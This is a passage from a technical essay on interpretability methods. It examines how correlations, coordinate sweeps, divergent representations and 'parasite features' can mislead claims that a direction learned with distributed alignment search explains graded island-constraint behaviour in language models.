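The study used 33 phrases, but the scores of the other 17 are not in its list. Suppose that they have the same mean as the sixteen and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the direction puts all 17 at the midpoint, 0. They add nothing to the numerator, and they add 17 × 1.5² = 38.25 to the variation in y:

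r = 37.35 / √(16 × 140.13) = 0.79

A correlation of 0.79 over 33 phrases looks like strong evidence of a graded mechanism, yet this direction cannot tell any two of the intermediate phrases apart. Other hypothetical directions do surprisingly well too:

| Where the direction puts the phrases | r over all 33 | r over the 17 intermediate ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clear phrases at the ends, intermediate ones at the midpoint | 0.79 | undefined |
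| Twelve training phrases at the ends, the other 21 at the midpoint | 0.68 | undefined |
| Clear phrases at the ends, intermediate ones all at the acceptable end | 0.64 | undefined |
| Clear phrases at the ends, intermediate ones around the midpoint in reverse order | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| All phrases in line with their scores, with even noise throughout | 0.79 | 0.68 |

In the fourth row, the positions of the intermediate phrases have a standard deviation of 0.3. Their order is reversed, but the overall correlation is still 0.60.

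A milder form of this problem occurs in psychology studies that test only people with very high or very low scores. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, show that such designs inflate correlations. If two normally distributed measures have a true correlation of 0.5, testing only people in the top and bottom quarters on one measure gives an observed correlation of about 0.62. They repeat an older warning that these designs can detect a linear relationship but not measure its strength.

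However, de Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, recommends selecting extremes for brain imaging, where each scan is expensive. In his simulations, scanning 30 people from the extremes of a group of 180 detected a correlation about as reliably as scanning 100 people at random. He adds that this selection inflates real correlations but leaves a true zero at zero. This reassurance does not carry over to a direction trained with DAS. The people at the extremes had no influence on how the scanner measured their brains, whereas the direction was trained to separate the extreme phrases in a way that changes the output, so a correlation over those phrases is large partly by construction.

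### Testing the intermediate phrases alone

The remedy is to report the correlation over only the intermediate phrases that had no role in training. Adding the four clear phrases that each training run held out would undo much of the benefit. With those four at the ends and the 17 others at the midpoint, r would be about 0.6 even though the direction would again contain no information about degree.

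Restricting the test to the middle also narrows the range of scores, which lowers a correlation even when the relationship is sound. In the last row of the table, it falls from 0.79 to 0.68. Rahbar (2026) encountered this problem in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, which compares how well classifiers for grammatical agreement transfer between 17 languages. Transfer declined with the grammatical distance between two languages (r = −0.66). For four languages, the classifier did no better than chance even on its own language, and removing those four weakened the correlation to −0.47. But they were also among the most distant languages, so Rahbar could not determine how much of the change came from removing bad measurements and how much from narrowing the range.

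Grand and colleagues tested whether the correlations depended only on the extreme items. In the 31 tests with significant results, they removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings, one at a time. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement between the human raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, because people agree less about the size of a medium-sized animal than about the size of a whale. The correlation was about three quarters of the agreement between raters both before and after, so the word vectors had captured more than the extremes.

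Measures other than correlation are also possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, learned directions from pairs of sentences in different categories, such as probable and impossible events. They used the positions of other sentences along these directions to predict how human participants would divide their answers between the categories. They warn that predicting the clear sentences correctly may be enough for a fairly high correlation, so they also report the average squared error and whether the predictions are most divided where people are. Their method handled some intermediate cases well. It predicted that 67% of people would answer "possible" for staying awake for five days, and 53% did. For five hours it predicted 94%, and the human figure was 100%. For five years it predicted 25%, and the human figure was 5%.

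Unlike the island study, Lepori and colleagues fitted the step from positions to predicted answers on graded human data, leaving out one sentence at a time. Each test sentence was new, but the fit had already used other intermediate sentences. The blocking direction was not fitted to any intermediate sentences, so its position correlation is the stricter test if computed on the right phrases.

### How large the correlation must be

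Preacher and colleagues give the standard formula for testing whether a correlation differs from zero with n items:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

To be significant at the usual 5% level, r must exceed 0.48 in absolute value with 17 phrases and 0.34 with 33. A significant r can still be very uncertain. For example, an r of 0.68 over 17 phrases has a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.87.

Here too, n is the number of phrases, not sentences. Treating the 3,300 projected sentences as independent observations would make a correlation of 0.04 significant. For example, Rahbar measured how strongly a direction from one language affected a model reading another, for all 272 ordered pairs of the 17 languages. The effect appeared to weaken with grammatical distance, with p = 0.0006 if the pairs were treated as independent, but p = 0.155 in a test that shuffled whole languages.

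Boguraev and Mahowald report absolute correlations because the direction's sign is arbitrary, but absolute values cannot average out to zero. If position and behaviour were unrelated, the average absolute correlation would still be about 0.14 with 33 phrases and 0.20 with 17. A more serious problem is that, on the intermediate phrases alone, a direction that reversed their order would get a perfect score of 1.

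Both problems disappear if the researcher uses the training phrases to decide which end is acceptable and then keeps the sign of the correlation. A negative correlation among the intermediate phrases then counts against the direction. Because the researcher now predicts the sign, a one-sided test is reasonable, and its 5% threshold for 17 phrases is a correlation of 0.41.

Researchers also rarely test just one site. With 12 layers, four positions in the joined phrase and three kinds of site, gpt2 has 144 sites to test. If none were related to the behaviour, about seven would pass a 5% test by chance. Dividing the 5% by 144 raises the correlation threshold for 17 phrases from 0.48 to about 0.77. Boguraev and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, a somewhat less strict version of this correction, when they compared filler–gap transfer with their control tasks.

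Such a correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers hold similar information, and a permutation test takes that similarity into account. The researcher shuffles the licensing scores among the 17 phrases, recomputes the correlation at all 144 sites and records the largest, then repeats this several thousand times. The largest real correlation is significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger one. Grand and colleagues used a simpler version, with 10,000 shuffles for each test, and then corrected for the number of tests.

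The search is a smaller problem for the island study's main claim, because the correlations were high across positions and the claim doesn't depend on the best one. But the results at different sites don't independently confirm each other, because they all use the same 33 phrases and scores. An accident in the choice of phrases would show up at many sites at once.

A significance test only checks a direction against the hypothesis of no relationship with the behaviour. Directions chosen without any knowledge of islands are a stricter baseline, because they may also track the behaviour to some extent. Lepori and colleagues compared theirs with random directions and with the directions along which activations vary most. Another of Rahbar's experiments shows that a meaningless baseline can score nearly as well as real training data. Training a model to imitate human brain responses to sentences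 raised its similarity to those responses from 0.10 to 0.34, but training on targets that no longer matched the right sentences could still achieve a similarity of 0.31 to those targets. For the blocking direction, the natural baseline is its control, which DAS trained on the same phrases with exchanged labels. If the control's positions follow the licensing scores just as closely, the correlation comes from the phrases and is little evidence about blocking.

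### When the words alone predict the behaviour

A direction can pass a careful test on intermediate phrases even if it encodes something that only correlates with acceptability. Boguraev and Mahowald looked for such cues with GloVe, the same kind of word vectors that Grand and colleagues used. They trained a simple classifier on 15 of the 16 clear phrases, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each phrase. The classifier was right for 75% of the phrases when it used only the vector of the first verb, and for all of them when it used the average vector of the whole first verb phrase.

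GloVe assigns each word one fixed vector that doesn't depend on the sentence, its gap or the language model, so separating these two groups requires no syntactic processing. Ordering the intermediate phrases may not require any either, since Grand and colleagues showed that such vectors can capture matters of degree. The classifier could therefore serve as a baseline for the position correlation if one applied it to the 17 other phrases and correlated its output with the licensing scores. If word vectors reached a correlation of 0.60 and the learned direction reached 0.65, the direction would have added little.

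Transitivity is the most obvious single suspect, and Boguraev and Mahowald say they cannot rule it out. A partial correlation estimates what remains of the relationship between position X and behaviour Y after removing what a third variable Z can account for:

r(XY·Z) = [r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)] / √( [1 − r(XZ)²] [1 − r(YZ)²] )

Partial correlation cannot separate transitivity from acceptability in the 16 clear phrases, because each fully predicts the other. The other 17 phrases may include exceptions. Suppose that, among these, position and licensing correlate at 0.60, and that transitivity correlates with position at −0.70 and with licensing at −0.60. The partial correlation is then (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.32. With 17 phrases and one variable removed, the significance threshold is about 0.50, so this result would not show whether any relationship remained.

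Whether a verb has an object is easy to record without error, but other possible confounds, such as whether a phrase describes a single event, depend on ratings. Controlling for a noisy rating removes too little of the confound's effect. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* quotes a formula for this that multiplies the confound's true correlations by the reliability of its measurement. Suppose that position and behaviour correlate at 0.60 only because both depend on event structure, with true correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. Controlling for a perfect measure of event structure would reduce the partial correlation to 0, but a measure with a reliability of 0.6 would leave it at 0.38. More data make this worse, because the remaining correlation is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs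 Is Harder than You Think*, found that the false positive rate of such analyses can approach 100% in large samples.

Better items solve more of the problem than better statistics. "I know what she opened the fridge and grabbed" has an object after the first verb but describes a single event, and many speakers would probably accept it. Adding phrases like this, along with unacceptable ones whose first verb has no object, would break the link between transitivity and acceptability. Researchers can also change a suspicious feature while keeping the same words. "Turned on the lights and saw" and "turned the lights on and saw" describe the same event, but the word before *and* is a noun in the first and a particle in the second. If both versions get the same licensing score from the model but are far apart along the direction, the direction is responding to the word before *and*. The new phrases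 would need their own licensing scores, which take minutes to compute, and human ratings if the claim involves people.

Transitivity may be part of the model's mechanism and not just a confound. Fergus and Goldberg found that a missing object predicts human ratings even after they account for meaning, and a model may use the object to decide whether a gap can follow. If it does, a direction that encodes transitivity would be part of the mechanism, and controlling for transitivity statistically would remove the mechanism too. A partial correlation near zero shows that the direction carries nothing relevant beyond transitivity, but not that the model ignores transitivity. Testing whether it does requires intervening on matched phrases, for instance by swapping only between phrases that both have an object.

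### Noise and the shape of the relationship

Noise in either measure lowers the observed correlation. De Haas gives the usual formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 for the behavioural score and 0.95 for the position, even a perfect relationship would give an r of about 0.82.

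To estimate the reliability of the wh-licensing score, one could score each phrase again with other continuations, such as a comma and *a* in place of the full stop and *the*, and correlate the two sets of scores across phrases. This would be a better check than comparing two halves of the 400 sentence pairs for each phrase, which would agree very closely because they share the same second verb and the same two continuations.

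Some of the error is systematic, however. Verbs such as *won*, which don't need an object, lower the licensing score, and they occur mainly in the unacceptable group. A direction at the second verb could therefore correlate with the scores only because it encodes whether that verb needs an object. To correct for this, one could score the same verb in a plain sentence, such as "I know what she won", and measure the island effect as the drop in licensing score from the plain sentence to the joined phrase. If *won* scored 3.0 in the plain sentence and 0.8 after "baked cookies and", the drop would be 2.2.

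The ordinary correlation also assumes a linear relationship, which the hypothesis of a graded mechanism doesn't require. There may be many layers between the direction and the output, and they can stretch one part of the scale and compress another. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items, so it fits the hypothesis better. Grand and colleagues used a related measure, the share of all pairs of items that the positions and the ratings put in the same order. This measure is less sensitive to a few extreme items than an ordinary correlation, and random positions would score 50%.

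Using rank correlation does not fix a bad choice of phrases, though. If all 17 intermediate phrases score between the two clear groups and the direction puts them at one point, the rank correlation over all 33 phrases is 0.91, higher than the ordinary correlation. Over the 17 alone, a high rank correlation with a lower ordinary one suggests a curved relationship, which is compatible with a faithful direction. The opposite pattern suggests that one or two unusual phrases produce the result, and a plot of the 17 points will usually show which ones.

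### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

In their appendix, Boguraev and Mahowald correlated positions with human ratings and found even stronger relationships than with the models' own scores. Human answers are the right standard for a study of human judgment, like that of Lepori and colleagues, but the standard for faithfulness is the model's behaviour, because a direction might capture what people find acceptable while the model's predictions depend on something else.

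The two standards can give different results even when the model agrees fairly well with people. If positions correlate with human ratings at 0.95, and human ratings correlate with the model's scores at 0.70, the correlation between positions and the model's scores could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89.

The sixteen clear phrases offer a simple explanation for the stronger match with people. Human ratings vary less within each of the two classes, relative to the gap between them, than the models' scores do. Over these phrases, a direction that encodes only the two classes correlates at 0.98 with human ratings and at 0.93 with each of the three models' scores. It would therefore match people better without encoding anything else about human judgment. How much of the difference this explains over all 33 phrases depends on the ratings and scores of the other 17.

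Over all sixteen clear phrases in the same list, human ratings and gpt2's scores correlate at 0.91, but the correlation is 0.09 within the acceptable group and 0.00 within the unacceptable group. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the range within each group is so narrow. Still, almost all of the overall correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, so we can learn little from these phrases about whether gpt2 matches human judgements of degree.

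### What the published correlations support

Boguraev and Mahowald's effect correlation supports the claim that the direction from ordinary questions works in joined phrases roughly in proportion to how strongly the model links *what* to the gap. It does not explain what weakens the link in the unacceptable phrases.

Their position correlation supports the claim that the activations contain information separating phrases by acceptability before the sentence is complete, and that DAS can find it from twelve examples. It is less certain that the direction also orders the intermediate phrases. Under the assumptions above, a two-class direction would reach a correlation of about 0.79 in gpt2. A much higher value would be hard to explain without some correct order in the middle, while a lower value could come from either kind of direction. The 0.79 depends on the assumed spread of 1.5, and would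 be higher if the intermediate scores were closer together. Boguraev and Mahowald have published their code, and computing a signed correlation over the 17 remaining phrases would require no new training. Even a strong correlation could be explained by transitivity or word choice, and it would still come from observing the model. Testing whether the output changes by degrees along the direction requires setting the position by hand.

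## Changing the learned coordinate by controlled amounts

In a sweep, the researcher takes one sentence, sets its position on the learned direction to a series of values, and records the model's output at each. The formula is

h′ = h + (c − h·a)a

where h is the sentence's own activation and c is the chosen position. An ordinary swap is the special case c = s·a, in which a source sentence supplies the position. For example, if a = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (1, 2), the position h·a is 2.0. Setting it to 0.5 gives h′ = (1, 2) − 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.1).

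To test the blocking direction, one could take "I know what she baked cookies and won", move its coordinate along that direction in steps towards the average for "looked down and saw", and plot the model's prediction at each step. The words stay the same throughout, so differences between verbs or objects can't produce the resulting curve, as they could produce a correlation over natural phrases. The curve doesn't show which property the direction encodes. But if the direction encodes whether the first verb has an object, the curve shows how that information affects the prediction.

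The sentence with *that* serves as a control. If the direction controls the link between filler and gap, sweeping it should change the prediction after "I know what she baked cookies and won" much more than after "I know that she baked cookies and won". If it only pushes the model towards a full stop, both predictions will shift, and the wh-licensing score will hardly change.

### Reading the curve

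In this invented example, five natural phrases have positions 0 to 4 on a direction. The entries are the log-odds of a gap after *what*. Five possible results of sweeping the phrase at position 0 along the direction appear below the natural phrases.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural phrases | −2.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Match | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
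| Partial match | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Threshold | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Saturation | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flat | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

A match means that changing this coordinate alone reproduces the differences between the natural phrases. In the partial match, the slope is 0.4, compared with 1.02 for the natural phrases, so the coordinate reproduces about 39% of the trend. The rest must depend on something the sweep held fixed, such as another direction or the activations at earlier words, which can still affect later words through attention.

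A threshold suggests that the model uses the coordinate as a switch and that the grading among natural phrases comes from something else. If the curve saturates, the coordinate has had nearly its full effect by position 2, so it can't explain why the natural phrases at 2, 3 and 4 differ. A flat curve means that changing this coordinate alone does not change the output, perhaps because later layers ignore it or can recover the same information elsewhere.

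An ordinary swap from position 0 to position 4 shifts the log-odds by 4.0 in each of the match, threshold and saturation rows, so it can't distinguish them. The position correlation can't either, because it uses only the natural phrases and stays above 0.99 whatever the sweep shows.

Averaging over sentences can hide a threshold. Suppose the responses to four sentences each jump from −2 to 2, but at positions 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Their average at positions 0 to 4 is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, which is exactly the matching curve, although none of the individual responses is gradual. Researchers should plot the individual curves as well.

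The output could realistically jump at a threshold instead of changing gradually. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) uses the term "stable regions" for parts of activation space where small changes barely affect the output. The paper studies them in Qwen2-0.5B, one of the models in the island study, by moving an activation from one prompt's value to another's and measuring the output at 50 evenly spaced points. A sweep with only two or three points could miss a jump or make it look gradual.

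A straight line can also be misleading if the intervention is close to the output. The log-odds of two words are a linear function of the model's final activation, apart from a normalisation step, so a sweep there gives a nearly straight line for almost any direction. *reward-lens* (2026) reports straight lines for concepts such as agreement and verbosity in Skywork, a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. The slopes range from 0.77 to 1.00, and each is 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the direction that determines the score. One would expect such a constant ratio if there were little non-linear computation between the intervention and the score. If so, the straight lines may reflect the model's last step more than how it represents agreement. In a second reward model, ArmoRM, all the slopes were below 0.01.

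### Choosing the range and the controls

The positions should stay within the range that natural sentences occupy. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies AI agents that ask for help when they could act. It tests two settings. The first moves an activation to the average position of the cases in which the agent acted, and the second moves it past that point by the full distance between the averages for asking and acting. If the averages were 2 for asking and −1 for acting, the second setting would be −4. The headline results use the second setting, which may lie beyond anything the agent normally produces, but the paper also reports results for the first.

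Its random-direction control is lenient because it hardly moves the activation. A sweep can avoid this by moving the activation as far along a control direction as along the learned one at every step. It also needs more than a few control directions. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares four sizes of push along a number-magnitude direction with pushes along ten random directions. Even if the number-magnitude direction beats all ten, another random direction would do the same one time in eleven.

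A model may still use a direction even if the curve is flat. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests whether language models represent what causes what. Removing the component along one direction reduced a measure of the model's internal comparison by 96.3%, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Yet setting the same component to a more plausible value did not flip the model's yes-or-no answer. The direction seems to be necessary for the comparison but not sufficient to determine the answer.

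Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, varied two coordinates together. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and found a direction for each number, one of them with DAS. The two directions span a plane in the 3,584-dimensional activation space. As they moved an activation around this plane, the model's answer changed predictably, and lines of equal probability ran roughly parallel to the boundary where the answer switches. The probability therefore depended mainly on the activation's distance from that boundary. A similar two-dimensional sweep can expose parasite features, which the next section covers.

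### Training on target distributions

Ordinary DAS rewards the source's expected continuation without limit, so it can favour a direction that makes the model more confident than it was on the source. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 on the source, and a swap produces 0.95 and 0.05. The DAS loss for the first answer falls from 0.36 to 0.05 (−log 0.70 and −log 0.95), so training prefers the exaggerated result. A loss that compares whole distributions would penalise it. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the output q from the target τ:

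KL(τ ‖ q) = Σ τᵢ log(τᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 when the swap reproduces 0.70 and 0.30, and 0.32 for the exaggerated result.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The researcher lists the possible answers, states how a swap should change their probabilities, and takes the numbers from the unmodified model. In a question with options labelled X, C, P and A, a model might give C a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each. Dividing by their sum, 0.85, gives the distribution (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). If this question is the source, the swap should produce the same distribution over the base question's four options, in order, whatever letters label them. The method learns a subspace that produces this result when swapped.

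They trained it on 2,241 school science questions with Gemma-2 2B and tested it on 589 pairs of held-out questions. When they trained on the model's full answer distribution, the KL divergence from the source's distribution after a swap averaged 0.020, compared with 0.117 when they trained on only the model's top answer and 0.090 when they trained on the correct answer. In 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the swap transferred that wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the full distribution, 79.3% with the top answer and 72.1% with the correct answer. Training on a target that kept the top answer's probability but spread the rest evenly gave 84.7%, so most of the benefit came from preserving the model's confidence.

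Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that takes a requested distribution and computes an edit within the subspace, without a source sentence. On a multiple-choice task, the model gave the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. For the carry in addition, the figure was 63.7%, compared with 50.8% for a swap from a real source and 50% for chance.

They then requested intermediate distributions, such as an even split between two answers. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The average error was 0.10 with the controller, 0.18 with a swap from the training prompt whose distribution was closest to the request, and 0.44 with no edit. This shows that edits within the subspace can produce graded output. It is weaker evidence that the model's own intermediate states lie in that subspace, because half of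 the controller's training requests were random distributions. When a direction is trained only on clear cases, a sweep along it tests intermediate outputs that were not part of the training.

Concept DAS (Bao et al., ICLR 2026) also matches distributions, but its target is the source's probabilities for all possible next words. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. This target is suitable only if the base should behave exactly like the source. In the island sentences, the likely words after *saw* and *won* differ for reasons unrelated to extraction, and a direction trained on the full distribution might transfer those differences too.

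*Whose Effect Is It?* compares Concept DAS with ordinary DAS in fourteen models. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Depending on the model, the median effect of ordinary DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that amount, while that of Concept DAS was 0.91 to 1.06 times that amount. Using a graded target therefore removes most of the exaggeration at this activation.

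A learned direction can reproduce the right probabilities even at a site inside the network that contributes nothing measurable to them in normal processing. The study identified 4,630 combinations of layer and word region at which swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region. Ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 4,300 of them, and Concept DAS did at 3,720. When the researchers instead trained a direction to match the effect of a whole swap at the same site, its effect stayed close to that target.

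### Continuous variables with a two-way answer

A hypothesis can contain continuous variables even when the test does not check them by degrees. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They described each question by two differences, in base-10 logarithms:

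- number difference = log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96
- unit difference = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2

The sum is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. Using DAS, the researchers took the number difference from one source question and the unit difference from another, and inserted both into a base question. The expected answer was the first quantity if the inserted differences had a positive sum, and the second otherwise.

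In Qwen3-4B-Base, the IIA on held-out metric lengths ranged from 0.876 to 0.955 across four layers and three seeds, where chance was 0.5. Three alternative hypotheses scored lower at every reported layer. One used the two lengths converted to a common scale, another used the two numbers and two units separately, and the third used the difference between the numbers together with the two separate units.

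These results favour the two differences over the alternatives, but they don't show that the model represents the differences continuously. If the unit difference is −2, number differences of 2.5 and 4 give the same expected answer, so a subspace that distinguished only "somewhat larger" from "much smaller" could pass many of the tests. Another analysis by Sasaki and colleagues suggests that the model relies on coarse information. When they predicted its preferences with linear models, the signs of the two differences accounted for 44% of the variation that the exact sum left unexplained, but the continuous differences accounted for only 7%. For the closest comparisons, the figures were 70% and 4%.

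A sweep could test this directly by keeping the unit difference fixed, varying the number difference in small steps, and checking whether the model's preference changes steadily or jumps when the number difference changes sign. A single coordinate c would not be enough, because each variable occupies 512 dimensions in this study. One could instead insert the average activation of examples with a given number difference, within the subspace for that variable.

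### States the model never produces

A sweep, like a swap, can create a combination of coordinates that the model never produces by itself. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem for every swap. They call states like (1, 1) divergent representations.

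They measured divergence with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. Three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS, produced more divergence than this baseline.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies activations h by a matrix W and Wv = 0, then adding v doesn't change the product, because W(h + v) = Wh. Divergence can also be harmless when the model uses only the sign of a coordinate and the intervention preserves that sign. But a change that leaves the final output the same can still alter intermediate steps, which would matter to a claim about those steps.

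Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They give a small example with four natural activations:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores 0.25 and 0.5
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with score 0

The score is the sum of three hidden units, and a positive score means class A. The third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when this is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 for all four natural activations. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation raises its score to 0.5. The third unit supplies this entire score, even though the intervention seems to have turned B into A.

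A sweep does not solve this problem. If we add a fraction t of the difference, the activation becomes (0.5t, 0.5t, 1, −0.5t), and the third unit receives 1.5t − 1. The other two units stay at 0 throughout.

| Fraction t | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The curve has a threshold and then a graded rise that passes through both natural scores of class A. The model does not use this mechanism on any natural input, although the curve makes it look plausible.

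Harmful effects may also not appear in the sentences a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the intervention, the network outputs A when this value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Naturally, the value would not produce C until it reached at least 1. They therefore recommend reporting divergence and repeating interventions in different contexts, which for a sweep means using several base sentences.

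Another check moves the altered activation to the nearest point among the natural activations of the target class and their weighted averages. In the example, this switches the third unit off and the score returns to 0. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the nearest point here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and it also scores 0. The model may not treat an average of natural states as natural, so this check can also remove a genuine effect.

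### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that compares the altered activation with an average of natural activations from inputs that already have the values the swap should produce. They tested this with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on the new term, the altered activations moved closer to the natural ones and IIA did not fall.

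They then modified the term to apply only within the learned subspaces and used it as the only training loss. They tested this on small networks that sort artificial data into ten classes. The Earth Mover's Distance fell from 0.032 with the ordinary loss to 0.007 with the new one, while IIA was 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively. The high IIA is more informative than it would be after ordinary DAS, because the new loss never used the output.

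The modified loss also improved transfer between groups of classes. Across 30 training runs, those with lower divergence tended to have higher IIA on the classes left out of training (R² = 0.73). But the runs used three different losses, and other differences between these losses may explain part of the correlation. Grant and colleagues tested the modified loss only on artificial data. It also reduces all divergence along the learned subspaces, whether harmful or harmless.

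The method would be hard to apply to islands because it needs natural examples of the intended combination. No ordinary sentence contains "baked cookies and won" and also allows extraction as freely as "looked down and saw". Researchers can still measure how far each altered activation is from its nearest natural neighbours and plot this distance below the output curve. If the output changes only where the distance also rises sharply, the output curve is poor evidence about normal processing. However, a small distance does not guarantee that the change is harmless, and moving away from natural activations need not be harmful. In the number-comparison study, the activations for different numbers lie on a curve, but the model compares the numbers using their positions along a straight direction, so an altered activation can leave that curve without necessarily causing harm.

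## False mechanisms that can pass both tests

A learned direction can flip the output on every held-out item, and positions along it can closely follow a graded behaviour, even if the model does not use that direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. One direction in the activation separates the inputs, an unrelated direction steers the output, and the learned map joins the two. They call the result a parasite feature. Two of the co-authors, Boguraev and Mahowald, also worked on the island study.

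### A rule that English does not have

"The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both call for *is*. Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that gets this right and add a neuron that is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. But the model's activations now contain one direction that separates subjects by gender and another that controls the number of the verb. With a learned direction halfway between these two, a researcher could turn *is* into *are* in the sentence about the man by replacing the value along that direction with the value from the sentence about the woman, as if the model chose plural verbs for female subjects.

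Two dimensions are enough to show why. Let an activation consist of a gender coordinate and a verb coordinate, and let the output depend only on the verb coordinate, with *are* above 1 and *is* otherwise. The base is b = (−2, 0), for *man*, the source is s = (2, 0), for *woman*, and the direction is a = (1, 1)/√2. Then:

- s − b = (4, 0)
- (s − b)·a = 4/√2 = 2.83
- h′ = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

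The verb coordinate has risen from 0 to 2, so the output is now *are*. Changing the gender coordinate alone would not have changed the output. Replacing the whole activation would have given (2, 0), and the output would have stayed *is*.

New sentences would not reveal the problem. Suppose the gender coordinate lies between −2.5 and −1.5 for masculine subjects and between 1.5 and 2.5 for feminine ones, while the verb coordinate lies between −0.2 and 0.2 for both. After a swap, the verb coordinate is

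½(s₁ − b₁) + ½(s₂ + b₂)

where the subscript 1 marks gender and 2 marks the verb. With a masculine base and a feminine source, this is at least 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the output flips for every such pair. With two subjects of the same gender it is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the output stays as it was.

### When a map can join two directions

Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible linear map will join the two directions under three conditions:

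- Far enough along the steering direction the model always gives one output, and far enough the opposite way it always gives the other.
- The separating direction divides the inputs into two groups with a gap between them.
- The inputs within each group lie close together compared with the distance between the groups.

The third condition has an exact form:

margin / spread > (reach + threshold) / separation

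Along the steering direction, the threshold is the point where the output is certain to have changed, the margin is the smallest distance between any natural activation and that threshold, and the reach is the largest distance between any natural activation and zero. Along the separating direction, the spread is the largest difference within a group, and the separation is the smallest difference between the groups. In the example, the condition is 0.8/1 > 1.2/3, or 0.8 > 0.4.

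A linear map can multiply the difference in gender by some factor before adding it to the verb coordinate. Any factor between 0.4 and 0.8 satisfies the inequality. The lower bound ensures that a masculine and a feminine subject, which differ by at least 3, always shift the verb coordinate by more than 1.2. The upper bound ensures that two subjects of the same gender never shift it enough to cross the threshold. The two directions may not coincide, but the conditions do not require the model to connect them.

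Ordinary DAS has less freedom, because a rotation can't stretch anything. When the two directions are perpendicular, the factor is at most ½, which it reaches when the learned direction is at 45° to both. The theorem for rotations therefore has stricter conditions. Half the separation must exceed the reach plus the threshold, and a group's spreads along the two directions must total less than twice the margin. The example meets these conditions too, since 1.5 > 1.2 and 1 + 0.4 < 1.6.

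The proofs treat a swap within a group as correct if it does not change the output. This assumes that the network's ordinary output already fits the hypothesised rule. A model that adds correctly meets this requirement for a hypothesis about carrying, but no ordinary model meets it for the gender rule, which requires *are* whenever the subject is a woman. In the gender experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to change nothing when both subjects had the same gender.

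It is harder to say when two directions are unrelated. The paper offers two signs that it considers sufficient but not necessary. One is that the features are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving an activation along the separating direction doesn't move the steering boundary. For islands, the answer is unclear from the data, because a direction that joins the first verb's object to the gap might be a parasite or part of the real mechanism.

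### How a parasite feature can track graded behaviour

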